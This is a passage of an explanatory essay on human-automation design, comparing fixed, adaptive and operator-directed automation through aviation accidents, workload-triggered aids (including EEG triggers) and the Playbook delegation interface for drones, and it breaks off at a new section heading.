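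Shneiderman was mainly concerned with responsibility. He argued that people who understand and control a system will accept responsibility for what they do with it. A mishap at the second debate showed how responsibility can become less clear when a user doesn't understand the system. A colleague photographed the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was itself a sort of agent. Almost all the pictures were unusable because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman accepted part of the blame for not explaining the camera, and thought that the photographer and the manufacturer might share the rest. Yet the camera, like the autothrottle, had followed a fixed rule. It focused on whatever was in the centre.

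### When a simple system leaves too much to people

Maes replied that direct manipulation suited the computers of 20 years earlier, when nothing on a machine changed unless its user changed it. The Web changed constantly, its users were less expert, and they had more to keep track of. Maes expected people with too much work to delegate some of it to software, as they do to assistants. One of the laboratory's agents, Letizia, collected keywords from the pages a person visited and looked ahead for others of interest, which a fixed tool would have left to the user.

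The two positions were partly compatible. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Automation*, note that both speakers later agreed that users should be able to manipulate software agents directly. This agreement does not settle how much an agent should do before its user intervenes.

The main counterargument from aviation is that fixed automation can also be clumsy and add work at the worst moments. *Automation Vulnerabilities* (Rosenkrans, 2014) describes a US working group that examined how pilots manage the flight path of highly automated jets. Some pilots told the group that they had struggled to get back to the best path using automatic modes alone after air traffic control suddenly changed their route. Switching to manual control to clear up the confusion could cause further problems.

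When a system is too simple for its setting, people have to handle the difficult cases. Hornbæk and colleagues explain that if designers automate everything they can, the operator is left with the tasks that were too hard or too expensive to automate. The operator may also be out of practice. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and the NTSB concluded that the captain would probably have noticed the falling airspeed and added power if training had included more manual flying.

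Defenders of fixed automation can answer that people are good at adapting their tools. In the opening paper of Sarter and Woods's 1993 report, Woods observes that practitioners often use new machines in ways their designers did not intend, to suit the circumstances. A simple machine with a resourceful operator may therefore cope with more than the machine could alone. But adapting the machine adds to the operator's work and can fail under pressure. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* notes that Boeing's manuals did not mention Asiana's routine with the flight directors. The routine would have restored the airspeed control on flight 214, but the instructor missed a step.

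Although the NTSB recommended simplicity elsewhere, it recommended a more adaptive low-speed alert that would take account of airspeed, altitude and the time the engines need to respond. The aircraft's existing alert was meant for cruising flight, where a crew has plenty of height in which to recover, and on the approach it sounded only 11 seconds before impact. Pilots might find it harder to predict when the more adaptive alert would sound. But an unexpected warning leaves the controls as they were, whereas an unexpected change of mode can leave a pilot without the airspeed control they are counting on. The case for predictability is therefore stronger for automation that takes or gives up control than for automation that only warns.

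## The case for letting the system decide

Fixed automation leaves its operator to handle whatever its designers did not plan for, often at a busy moment. An adaptive system could take over some of that work without waiting for instructions. The main argument for letting it do so is that the operators who most need help have the least attention left to ask for it.

Asking for help is itself a task. The operator has to notice that they are falling behind, choose a job to hand over and give the instruction while still doing the work that is overloading them. Flight crews given a new runway late in a descent face the same problem.

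People may also not realise that they need help. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026) cites a 2023 flight-simulator experiment in which participants showed physical signs of fatigue while their performance stayed fairly stable. Judging by their performance alone, they would have had little reason to ask for help. A fighter pilot who has lost consciousness cannot ask for help at all, but a ground-collision avoidance system can still pull the aircraft up.

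This argument assumes the system can recognise the need for help sooner or more reliably than the operator. It also applies mainly to decisions made in the moment, since an operator with time to spare could arrange some help in advance.

### The adaptive loop

An adaptive system measures something about the operator or the task and infers from this whether the operator needs help. If the result crosses a threshold, the system takes over part of the work. It keeps measuring, and hands the work back once the need seems to have passed.

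Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues tested such a loop with 40 students in a simplified air traffic control simulation (*Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, 2002). The students had to find aircraft on a radar display and clear them to land before they collided or reached the airport. They also watched a gauge on a second screen and pressed a key whenever its pointer left the green zone. This secondary task provided the loop's measurement.

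During training, the researchers recorded each student's average score on the gauge and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the score varied. In the experiment, the system automated part of the radar task if the score fell one standard deviation below the student's average. The student got the whole task back when the score reached one standard deviation above the average. For example, a student who averaged 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, would get help below 60 percent and keep it until they reached 80. Changes took effect only at the end of a full minute, and the students got no warning.

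Four groups of eight students each received help with a different part of the task: finding aircraft, analysing information about them, deciding which to deal with first, or issuing clearances. A fifth group worked without help. Automatic clearances gave the best results. In the second of two trials, the group with automatic clearances cleared more aircraft than the unaided group even while working manually.

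A system can detect overload correctly and still make it worse, as happened when it helped students with analysis. This help was a table listing each aircraft's speed, direction, distance and risk of collision. Students scored lower on the gauge when the table was on, probably because it gave them more to read. The loop kept the table on when scores were low, so students who received it were unlikely to score well enough to turn it off.

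The students' overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups with adaptive help and the group without it. The experiment provides evidence that some forms of adaptive help improve performance, but little evidence that they make the work feel easier.

### Five kinds of trigger

The gauge score is one of many possible triggers. A 1992 review by Parasuraman and colleagues, summarised in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, divides them into five kinds. The kinds differ in how quickly they work, what errors they tend to make and how much they require of the operator.

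| Trigger | What starts the change | Delay | Likely errors | Extra work for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | An event specified in advance, such as an attack | Little, once the system detects the event | Ignores how well the operator is coping | None |
| Operator performance | A falling score on the main task or a secondary one | Tens of seconds to many minutes | Misses operators who keep up only through great effort | Often a secondary task |
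| Physiology | A change in heartbeat, pupils or brain activity | Seconds to about half a minute | Mistakes stress, fatigue or movement for workload | No task, but sensors to wear and calibrate |
| Model of the operator | A time when the model predicts poor performance | None, as it can act in advance | Treats all operators as alike | None |
| Hybrid | A combination of the others | Depends on the combination | The measures may share an error | Depends on the combination |

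The triggers that fit an individual operator most closely are also the hardest for that operator to predict. Performance triggers also provide help only after performance has worsened. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, tried to solve this second problem in a simplified air traffic control task. Their system assessed the controller's decisions and began suggesting solutions when too many of them would complicate the controller's later work. The aim was to prevent overload. But such a system needs its own standard for a good decision, and may offer unwanted advice to a controller with an unusual but sound plan.

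### Whether the timing of help matters

If help were equally useful at any time, designers could leave it on and would not need a trigger. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn tested whether timing matters with 24 pilots, in a study in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). The pilots flew a 60-minute simulation in which steering was difficult for the first and last 20 minutes and easier in between, much like the workload of takeoff, cruise and landing. They also managed fuel and watched for failures in an automated engine system.

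One group of eight received an altitude hold during the difficult periods, so they had to steer in only one dimension. During the easy period, they took over the engine task for ten minutes to keep them involved in it. A second group received these changes in reverse, with the altitude hold when steering was easy and the engine task when it was hard. A third group received neither change.

The pilots with well-timed changes did better than the other groups on all three tasks and rated their workload lower. They also noticed more failures of the engine automation, even after it had resumed control. The pilots with badly timed changes did no better overall than those with no changes, so adaptive automation can be as clumsy as fixed automation.

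However, the researchers had designed the difficult periods themselves and knew when they would occur, so their system did not have to detect that a pilot was overloaded. The study is therefore strong evidence that good timing is valuable, but not that a system can achieve it using a sensor.

Brian Hilburn and colleagues (1997) used a simple real-time trigger. Military air traffic controllers handled simulated arrivals with a "descent adviser", a program that calculated flight paths, detected conflicts between aircraft and suggested how to resolve them. The adviser was always off, always on, or on only when traffic density exceeded a threshold. The researchers assessed workload from the controllers' pupils and heart rate variability.

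Kaber and colleagues report that workload rose least when the adviser came on only in heavy traffic. An adviser that was always on gave less relief, even though it was just as available at the busiest times. In heavy traffic, the controllers' pupils were about as wide with the adviser always on as with it always off. This might be because their pupils had little room to widen further, which would make differences in workload harder to detect.

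In that experiment, the amount of traffic triggered the help, and the bodily measurements showed its effect. The controllers could see the traffic for themselves, so they could probably have predicted roughly when the adviser would appear. That makes the result encouraging for the trade-off, but it is weak evidence for systems that try to infer the operator's state.

The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues (2007) on supervising a drone and a ground robot came closer to doing that. Participants identified targets in the drone's video, rerouted the robot when obstacles blocked it, answered radio messages, and watched a map for icons that changed. The researchers varied the difficulty of the messages to create two levels of workload.

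In the manual condition, participants worked without help. In the static condition, an aid began identifying the drone's targets at a set point in the mission, regardless of how the participant was doing. In the adaptive condition, it did so only for participants who had detected fewer than 50 percent of the map changes. The aid did not help with the map, so any improvement in detecting map changes would have to come from the attention it freed.

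Before the aid started, participants detected about the same share of changes in all three conditions. Afterwards, they detected more with either kind of automation than without it, and more with adaptive than with static automation. Their answers to questions about the threat from enemy units followed the same pattern. These questions were a separate check, since the map task was both the trigger for the adaptive automation and a measure of its success.

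Participants rated their workload lower with adaptive or static automation than with none. Compared with static automation, adaptive automation reportedly improved their awareness of the situation but not their workload. This goes against the worry that automation starting by itself will make people less aware, at least in a simulation where the aid took over one well-defined job.

### A trigger based on brain activity

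A system that monitors the brain could in principle detect overload without a secondary task and before performance suffers. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tested such a system with 12 students finishing a three-year course at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. An EEG, or electroencephalogram, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As work gets harder, theta waves at the front of the head tend to get stronger and alpha waves further back tend to get weaker.

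The students first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. The software used recordings from these sessions to learn which signals best separated easy from hard work for each student, and to set a personal threshold. It classified about 75 percent of the recordings correctly, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. During the main test, it averaged its estimate over 30 seconds. The researchers chose that period with air traffic experts as a compromise, because with a shorter one the system would have responded sooner but switched the help on and off more often.

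When the estimate crossed the threshold, the radar display changed. It showed only critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio, made collision warnings more noticeable and hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector. The students still made all the decisions.

Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive display and one without. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five. The system switched on more often in heavy traffic than in light traffic (p = 0.04). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. In heavy traffic, the EEG estimate of workload was lower with the adaptive display than without it (p = 0.04). Over the whole scenario, the students also worked faster with the adaptive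 display (p = 0.045).

Their own ratings of workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire did not differ significantly (p = 0.068), although Aricò and colleagues treat them as confirming the other results. The ratings covered the whole scenario, including the easy part, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

The experiment shows that an EEG can trigger help during fairly realistic work, while people move and talk. The evidence that this benefits them is weaker. The experiment had only 12 students, and several results were only just significant, so some could be due to chance. The EEG estimate was also used both to trigger the help and as one of the measures of its success.

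A more basic problem is that no student used the simplified display all the time, so the improvement may have come from the display itself and not from the brain-based timing. Hilburn and colleagues could separate these two explanations because one of their conditions had the adviser always on.

An earlier trial by Abbass and colleagues (2014) used a trigger that combined EEG data with traffic complexity. Four air traffic control experts worked for 50 minutes each and thought they performed better with the adaptive system, but the difference was not statistically significant.

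### Wrong inferences

Better sensors would not solve every problem with these triggers. Vogl, of the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, separates several claims that designers tend to treat as one, each of which needs its own evidence. A sensor may record a pilot's heartbeat accurately without showing why it has changed. Even if the cause is high workload, the pilot may be coping well and in no danger of making a mistake. And even if a mistake is likely, a particular kind of help may not prevent it.

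The cause of a physiological change is often unclear because workload, stress, fatigue and surprise can have similar effects on the body. Adding sensors is of limited help, since several may react to the same disturbance and appear to confirm one another. A system that adjusts to each pilot by continually updating its record of what is normal for them may also gradually come to treat growing fatigue as normal.

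Different measures of workload can give opposite results about whether automation helps. Another chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua reports simulations in which air traffic controllers used software to detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft. Measurements of their pupils and heartbeats indicated that the software reduced their workload, but their own ratings indicated an increase. In the same situation, an adaptive system could therefore offer more help if it relied on one of these measures and less if it relied on the other.

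Even a fairly accurate system may often step in unnecessarily if overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded in 10 out of every 100 half-minute periods, and the system classifies 75 percent of both overloaded and normal periods correctly. It would detect about 7.5 of the 10 overloaded periods but raise about 22.5 false alarms in the other 90, so three-quarters of its interventions would be unnecessary. Aricò and colleagues cite a 1998 study that reached 95 percent accuracy with about 30 seconds of EEG. At that accuracy, the system would detect 9.5 overloaded periods and raise 4.5 false alarms, so about a third of its interventions would still be unnecessary.

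Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the system would then miss more operators who needed help. Whether to raise it depends on what the help does. An unnecessary highlight on a radar screen does little harm, but unnecessarily taking over the controls could confuse a pilot who was managing well.

Vogl illustrates cautious adaptation with an imaginary pilot who is flying an instrument approach by hand. At first the pilot shows some physical strain, but this is normal at that stage and the flying is accurate, so the system does nothing. Later, the pilot looks at a smaller part of the display, answers the radio more slowly and begins to drift off course. The system cannot determine whether the cause is fatigue or workload, but it can predict that the aircraft may soon drift too far, so it postpones a minor reminder for about half a minute.

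This approach avoids having to name the pilot's mental state and limits the harm from a wrong prediction. A system that steps in only when the evidence is strong, and then makes only small changes, will rarely surprise its operator, but it will not relieve them of much work. Vogl's proposal is a framework for future research, and nobody has yet shown that it leads to better decisions than a simpler system.

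### Switching back and forth

Each change can also cause problems, even if the system has a good reason for making it. *What to Automate* (2013) warns that changing the level of automation may temporarily reduce the operator's performance. Operators have to find out what happened to a task when they get it back, and when the system takes one over, they have to stop doing it and remember to monitor it.

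In a 2013 comparison by Lagu, Landry and Yoo, which Vogl describes, triggers based on heart rate led to more transfers of work between people and automation than triggers based on performance. The benefits varied between tasks.

Frequent switching can occur even with perfect measurements. If help succeeds, the operator's workload falls below the threshold and the system withdraws the help. The workload then rises and the help returns. Thermostats avoid a similar problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Kaber and colleagues used their two thresholds in much the same way, and allowed changes only once a minute. These measures make a system steadier but slower to respond, and may leave people with help they no longer need.

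Another difficulty in deciding when to withdraw help is that a calmer heartbeat may mean the operator has recovered, or only that the system is doing part of the work. If the operator is still tired, handing all the work back could return them to the state that triggered the help.

Warnings could make the changes easier to follow. The pilots in the 24-person study had clear signals before and after each change, unlike the students in Kaber and colleagues' experiment. But reading a warning also takes attention, and the system is most likely to issue one when the operator has little attention to spare.

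### Who has authority over the change

Some operators may reject an adaptive system even if it works well. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that people who value their skill at manual control may be unwilling to let a computer decide when they can use that skill. Part of the issue is that a commander or pilot remains accountable for the outcome after the system has changed who does what. Unpredictable behaviour, which concerned Billings and Woods, makes this harder to accept, since the operator may have to answer for a change they did not expect.

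Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo therefore recommend that, at least initially, researchers test adaptive systems that leave authority with the operator. Such a system could ask permission before changing anything, or announce a change and go ahead unless the operator objects. They make an exception for certain responses that protect the crew, which the system could carry out without permission.

An adaptive system is supposed to spare an overloaded operator effort, so asking permission partly defeats its purpose, because the operator has to read the request, judge it and reply. The system could instead announce a change and go ahead unless the operator objects. This requires less effort, but an operator too busy to notice the announcement has not really agreed to the change and may still be surprised by it.

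The exception for emergencies is easier to defend. If an aircraft is seconds from hitting the ground, waiting for the pilot to answer is more dangerous than an occasional false alarm, and the system can measure height and speed without inferring what the pilot is thinking. At the other extreme, postponing a minor reminder does little harm even if the system has misjudged the pilot. The case for letting the system decide is weakest when it would take over a major task based on an uncertain estimate of the operator's mental state. The operator could lose control of the task when they didn't need help, and might not be able to tell why.

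## The case for leaving the decision with the operator

An operator who orders a change in the automation knows when it will happen and why. The system does not have to estimate the operator's workload from signals such as heart rate, so it cannot get that estimate wrong. But the operator has to ask for the change, even when busy. The case for adaptable automation therefore depends on how quickly people can give instructions and how much detail they can safely leave out.

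Military drones made the question urgent. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) wrote that each drone then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers, who did much of their work with joysticks. DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted one person to control at least five aircraft. One person can't steer that many by hand, but could direct them as a quarterback directs a football team while also playing, by calling the name of a play that everyone has learned.

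Christopher Miller proposed instructing machines in a similar way, through delegation. Delegation means giving a subordinate a task, with some authority and resources to decide how to do it. In *Delegation Architectures*, he sets several conditions for this to work. The supervisor must stay responsible for the outcome, know what the subordinate cannot do, and be able to give either loose or detailed instructions. The subordinate must know the work well, and the two need a shared language for describing it, which took most of the engineering effort.

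### Five ways to instruct a subordinate

Miller distinguishes five methods of delegation, each giving the subordinate a different duty. The examples below are invented instructions to a drone that has to photograph a bridge.

| Method | Example | The subordinate's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Get pictures of the bridge" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that this is impossible |
| A plan | "Take off, follow the river, photograph the bridge and return" | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that this is impossible |
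| Things to avoid | "Don't fly over the village" | Avoid them if possible, and report if not |
| Things to include | "Take one picture from the north" | Include them if possible, and report if not |
| Priorities | "Sharp pictures matter more than a quick return" | Choose whatever serves the priorities best |

An operator who gives the drone a goal can predict the outcome but not the route. If they give it a plan instead, they can predict the route, but the drone will follow it even if fog hides the bridge. Operators can combine methods to limit the surprises that matter most to them. For example, an operator who sets a goal can also forbid flying over the village. This one extra instruction rules out the worst route, though the operator still does not know which route the drone will take.

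Priorities suit supervisors who must give instructions well in advance and cannot foresee the circumstances. Miller describes a system that allocated battlefield communications capacity according to a commander's priorities. In such a system, the commander assigns a value to each of several possible results, and the software compares its options by adding up the values.

Suppose a commander gives 10 points to sending an urgent request and 3 points to sending a routine report. If the network has room for either one request or four reports, the software sends the reports first because together they score 12 points. This might surprise the commander, even though he or she chose both numbers. Setting priorities can save a supervisor a lot of later work, but predicting their effect may require doing the same calculations as the software.

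### What the operator hands over

Delegated tasks also differ in size, which Miller describes along three dimensions. Abstraction is how broad the task is. Aggregation is how many resources the subordinate may use, such as one aircraft or a whole team. Authority is how far the subordinate may act without checking with the supervisor. Increasing any of the three raises the level of automation. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale mainly describes authority, so two systems at the same level could do jobs of very different sizes.

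Miller's example is a mission called "Overfly target", in which an aircraft flies close enough to a target to photograph it. The mission consists of getting airborne, flying to the target, taking the pictures and finishing the flight. Flying to the target is itself a series of flights between points on the route, called waypoints.

| What the operator commands | What the automation still decides |
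|---|---|
| The whole mission | Which aircraft to use, its route and how to carry out each stage |
| Each stage in turn | How to carry out that stage, including the route to the target |
| Each waypoint | How to fly from one waypoint to the next |

The automation's authority can differ between stages of a mission. Miller defines seven grades, from full authority with no duty to report down to no authority. In the grades between, the subordinate must report its actions, can be overruled, must wait for approval, can only recommend a plan, or can only comment on the supervisor's plan. An operator could give the automation full authority over the flight to the target but let it only recommend how to take the pictures. The operator would not know the route in advance, which may not matter, but would keep control of the photography.

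### Planning a mission with Playbook

Miller and several colleagues built the Playbook software around the comparison with team sports. One prototype, which they developed with Honeywell Laboratories, helped a person on the ground plan missions for a team of unmanned combat aircraft.

The prototype relied on a shared task model, a description of what the aircraft can do, arranged from broad tasks to narrow ones. Miller, Funk and colleagues illustrate the idea with a ground attack, which must include a flight in, an attack and a flight out. The flight in begins with take-off, and the aircraft may then assemble before continuing. The mission may also include suppressing the enemy's air defences with artillery, a decoy or an additional attack. The operator's screen and the planning software both use this model, so "Ground Attack" covers the same range of possibilities in both.

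To plan a mission, the operator first chooses one of three types, such as "Airfield Denial", which aims to stop an enemy from using an airfield. The operator then has to mark four places on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. When the operator presses "Finish Plan", the planner chooses the remaining tasks and, if the operator has not done so, the aircraft. An operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

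The operator can also specify the plan in more detail. For example, the menus let the operator choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed, and limit the altitude at take-off. The operator can also set waypoints to control the route, or drag a particular aircraft into the plan.

The planner checks the plan as it grows and can grey out options that earlier choices have made impossible. If it cannot complete the plan within the operator's constraints, for example because there is too little fuel to reach the targets, it reports this rather than silently dropping an instruction to make the rest work. The operator can then withdraw a choice and try again.

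After the operator makes five selections, the screen displays the planner's decisions, which the operator can change before take-off. This makes the aircraft more predictable, but reading the plan takes time that the count of five selections doesn't include. The aircraft may also depart from the plan in small ways, because separate software makes continual adjustments during the flight.

The prototype covered only part of what Miller had proposed. It accepted plans and things to include, but not goals or things to avoid, and users could not define new types of mission. It also could not handle missions already under way. Miller points out that if a drone is in the air when its operator orders an airfield denial mission, both should understand that the drone does not need to take off again. Human pilots would take this for granted, but the designers still had to build it into the system.

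### Giving more detail or less

The ground attack model shows how an operator moves along the trade-off. If the operator specifies only "Ground Attack", the aircraft may or may not assemble, and may leave the air defences alone or suppress them in one of three ways. Those two choices alone allow eight versions of the mission. The operator can reduce these to four by ruling out assembling, and to one by also specifying a decoy.

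Each selection takes a little time and makes the mission easier to predict. This operator reduces uncertainty by making decisions, whereas the delivery drone's operator did so by checking facts. Making decisions also removes options from the automation. If the operator has insisted on a decoy, the aircraft will use it even if artillery would have worked better. Extra detail can therefore make a system less adaptive and add to the operator's work.

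An operator in a hurry will accept more uncertainty. Miller, Funk and colleagues imagine a pilot ordering an accompanying drone to "Reconnoiter" an area. The order takes a moment to give and sets off complex behaviour, but the drone may choose any path and speed. They compare this to calling a play on a basketball court. The team can discuss plays in more detail during a time-out and invent new ones in the locker room between games.

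The right amount of detail also depends on who is giving the instructions. A senior commander with many aircraft may have to leave most of the planning to others, while a captain with a few may want to check every step. A design that fixed the amount of detail in advance would probably suit only one of them. Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, argue that delegation to machines should aim for all the flexibility a human supervisor has.

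Past a certain point, adding detail to a plan is useless. Miller, Funk and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets an aircraft's wing flaps to 3.17 degrees at an exact fraction of a second. Nobody can know that the aircraft will need this setting until just before it does, so the plan would be out of date before take-off. Even an operator with unlimited time could not make a mission completely predictable by planning it.

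Explicit instructions also help when something goes wrong. Miller notes that a supervisor can compare what a subordinate did with the instructions, then consider whether the subordinate received them, understood the terms and was capable of the task. When a system adapts because of its own estimate of the operator's workload, the operator has no instruction to compare with the result.

### Robots playing capture the flag

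Miller and Parasuraman expected flexible delegation to improve situation awareness as well as performance. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple version of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the experiment, participants could send robots to particular points by hand, assign them automated plays, or do both.

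In the first experiment, the opposing team was unpredictably offensive or defensive, and participants with the delegation interface won more often and finished sooner. In the second, participants did best when they could switch freely between plays and manual control, but they rated their workload slightly higher. The trade-off implies such an increase, since operators with more options have more decisions to make.

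Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* explains that the third experiment compared eight interfaces that varied two of Miller's dimensions, abstraction and aggregation. Abstraction ranged from directing robots point to point, to ordering plays such as patrolling a border, to ordering "superplays" such as a combined offence. Aggregation determined whether a command applied to one robot, the whole team, or any group the participant selected. Four interfaces fixed both dimensions, three let participants select the group, and the most flexible let them choose on both dimensions.

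Participants performed better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots, but not when they had eight. They also rated their workload higher with eight robots than with four, and higher when they could only direct robots from point to point than when they could use plays.

A likely explanation is that participants managing eight robots had too little time to benefit from the extra choices. Furukawa examined this by simulating the operator on a computer, with 1,000 games for each interface and team size. The model predicted high workload for the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots. But Furukawa built in the assumption that people take longer to decide when they have more options. The simulation therefore shows that the explanation fits the participants' ratings reasonably well, but does not provide independent evidence for it.

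The RoboFlag results give delegation limited support. Ordering whole behaviours took less effort than directing every movement, and letting operators choose between the two improved results but took slightly more effort. The advantage of flexibility was weakest when the operator had the most to supervise, which is when a designer would most want it. The main results concern performance and workload, so they provide little evidence of whether participants could predict what their robots would do.

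A later experiment used a task closer to real drone operations. Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, had six pairs of people share a pool of simulated drones while searching two neighbouring areas. The pairs had to deal with high-value targets, track military vehicles, mark civilian ones and answer chat messages. The experiment compared manual control, aids for managing the drones' cameras, and plays that automated both the cameras and the flying. Plays produced the highest accuracy and the best overall score.

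All 12 participants were men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown a drone or served in the military. Plays also automated more of the work than either alternative. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from the extra automation rather than from letting the operator decide when to use it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test a version in which the system called the same plays by itself.

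### When no stored plan fits

A playbook contains only what somebody thought of beforehand. Miller's group called the situations it does not cover "non-optimal play environments". In some of them the operator has no suitable play, and in others the nearest play fits poorly. The group ran three experiments on some of these conditions for the US Army.

The researchers worried that good plays might make people worse at handling the exceptions. Operators might become complacent, expect a play to work because it usually does, or lose practice at controlling the drones themselves. They might also show automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system offers without checking it against other information.

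Fern and colleagues cite this work and two other studies as evidence that Playbook improved performance and workload compared with manual control or with automating one drone at a time. The overall improvement is encouraging, but there could still be serious trouble in the few minutes when no play fits, and in a real mission those minutes might matter more than the overall improvement.

Letting operators combine plays with manual control may be a partial remedy. RoboFlag participants did best when they could do this, and Furukawa reports that less flexible interfaces were vulnerable to unexpected events and to automation that suited the situation badly. An operator who can steer a robot by hand does not have to rely on a poor play. But manual control helps only if the operator notices the problem in time and has kept up the skill to deal with it.

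Operators could also write new plays, either from scratch or by saving an existing plan. Miller, Funk and colleagues expected many uses of Playbook to require this. But the work would mostly happen before a mission, so it would not help an operator who discovers mid-flight that the play they need does not exist.

A play can be perfectly predictable even when it doesn't suit the situation. An operator who orders a border patrol knows that the robots will patrol the border, even while the opponents take the flag. The operator then has little time to find a better response.

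### When delegating costs more than it saves

The main objection to adaptable automation is that giving instructions can take more effort than it saves. Suppose a job done by hand takes 10 seconds of the operator's attention every minute, while an automated aid takes 20 seconds to set up and then 2 seconds a minute to watch. Over *t* minutes, the operator spends 10*t* seconds working by hand or 20 + 2*t* seconds using the aid. The two are equal when the job lasts 2.5 minutes.

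| Length of the job | Attention needed by hand | Attention needed with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 2.5 minutes | 25 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 50 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 100 seconds | 40 seconds |

The aid saves a minute of attention on a ten-minute job but more than doubles the work on a one-minute job, however well it performs. The job has to last five minutes for the aid to break even if the operator either has to set it up a second time because conditions have changed, or does not trust it and watches it for six seconds a minute instead of two.

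Adding up the seconds understates the problem, because the operator has to spend the 20 seconds on the aid all at once and at the start. An operator who has a quiet moment beforehand may hardly notice them, but during an emergency a 20-second delay could do more harm than the aid can make up for later.

Alex Kirlik analysed a case of this kind in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (1991), a report that led to a 1993 journal article. The analysis drew on a simulation in which people flew a scout helicopter over a partly forested area in search of cargo and enemy craft, and commanded four other helicopters by typing instructions. In one version, a single person had to do both jobs.

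The scout had an autopilot that could steer around trees, but it flew at no more than 75 percent of the top manual speed and used more fuel. The designers therefore expected people to fly by hand most of the time, switch on the autopilot before typing, and take over again after. None of the five people working alone did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one hardly used it. The other two used both methods, but were no more likely to use the autopilot while typing.

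The expected strategy took too long. To engage the autopilot, the operator had to mark a destination on a map and press a button, which took 5 to 10 seconds. Most typing sessions lasted 5 to 15 seconds, so setting up the autopilot could take longer than the typing it was meant to cover. Some messages were urgent, and delaying them increased the risk of losing a helicopter for the rest of the mission. The scout was safe to leave unsteered, because it would coast to a stop and stay at the same height.

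Kirlik built a mathematical model to find out which strategy would have been best. It divided the task into four states, according to whether the scout was under manual or automatic control and whether the operator had something to type. In each state, the operator could choose either kind of control. The model then calculated which choices would earn the most over a long period, given six quantities:

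- how long the autopilot took to engage;
- how long it took to disengage;
- how well the operator flew compared with the autopilot;
- how long each typing session lasted;
- how much time passed between sessions;
- how much each second of delay in typing cost.

In the model, the autopilot earned one point per second. Typing sessions lasted ten seconds on average, with 40 seconds between them. Suppose an operator flew 40 percent better than the autopilot and lost nothing by delaying a message. Always flying by hand would earn this operator 1.4 points per second between typing sessions, but the scout would earn nothing during them, so the average would be about 1.1. Switching to the autopilot for each typing session would raise the average to about 1.3 if the autopilot engaged in one second. If it took longer than seven seconds, always flying by hand was better.

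In the actual simulation, the autopilot took about eight seconds to engage, so even this skilled operator would have had no reason to use it as its designers intended. Urgent messages made switching even less attractive. When the penalty for each second of delay was five times what the autopilot earned in a second, switching was the best strategy only if the autopilot engaged within a second. With a slower autopilot, the operator did best to stay with one kind of control, much as three of the five people had done.

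The model shows that it can be sensible to ignore a technically sound aid, so a designer should not assume that operators who do so need more training. It does not prove that these people weighed the drawbacks this way, because Kirlik built it after seeing what they did and could not measure precisely how much harm a delayed message did. The two people who used both kinds of control may have had another reason for taking over, since the map cursor was sometimes too coarse to place the scout close enough to its cargo.

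A designer could use the same method before building anything, to work out how quickly an aid must engage to be worth using. This is also why it matters that Playbook could produce a plan from five selections. Five selections are easily justified for planning a long mission, but even five might be too many for an operator who needs a drone to hold its position for ten seconds.

An adaptive system might have handled Kirlik's task better, because software can detect that someone has started typing and could have switched on the autopilot without delaying the message. But the autopilot would still have needed a destination, and only the operator knew where the scout should go next. In a mixed design, the operator could have marked destinations in advance, and the software could have engaged the autopilot when typing began.

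### Whether operators choose well

Leaving the decision with the operator makes sense only if operators decide reasonably well. In the break-even example, they have to guess how long a job will last before deciding whether to set up the aid. Someone who expects a ten-minute job to take two minutes will do it by hand and spend an extra minute of attention on it.

People often make suboptimal decisions about when to engage automation, according to *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025), which cites earlier work suggesting that they may misjudge how difficult a task is. This weakens the claim that operators always know best when they need help. It does not show that an adaptive system would decide better, since these systems also make errors about when people need help.

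Extra choice may also bring no benefit. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, showing more of what it was doing and why. Letting people choose how transparent it was did not make them more accurate than a fixed setting did. Participants chose what information to see, not which tasks to hand over, so the result applies only indirectly to delegation. It suggests that designers should offer a choice when operators know something the designer could not, such as where a helicopter needs to go next, and otherwise decide for them.

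## The case for sharing the decision and explaining it

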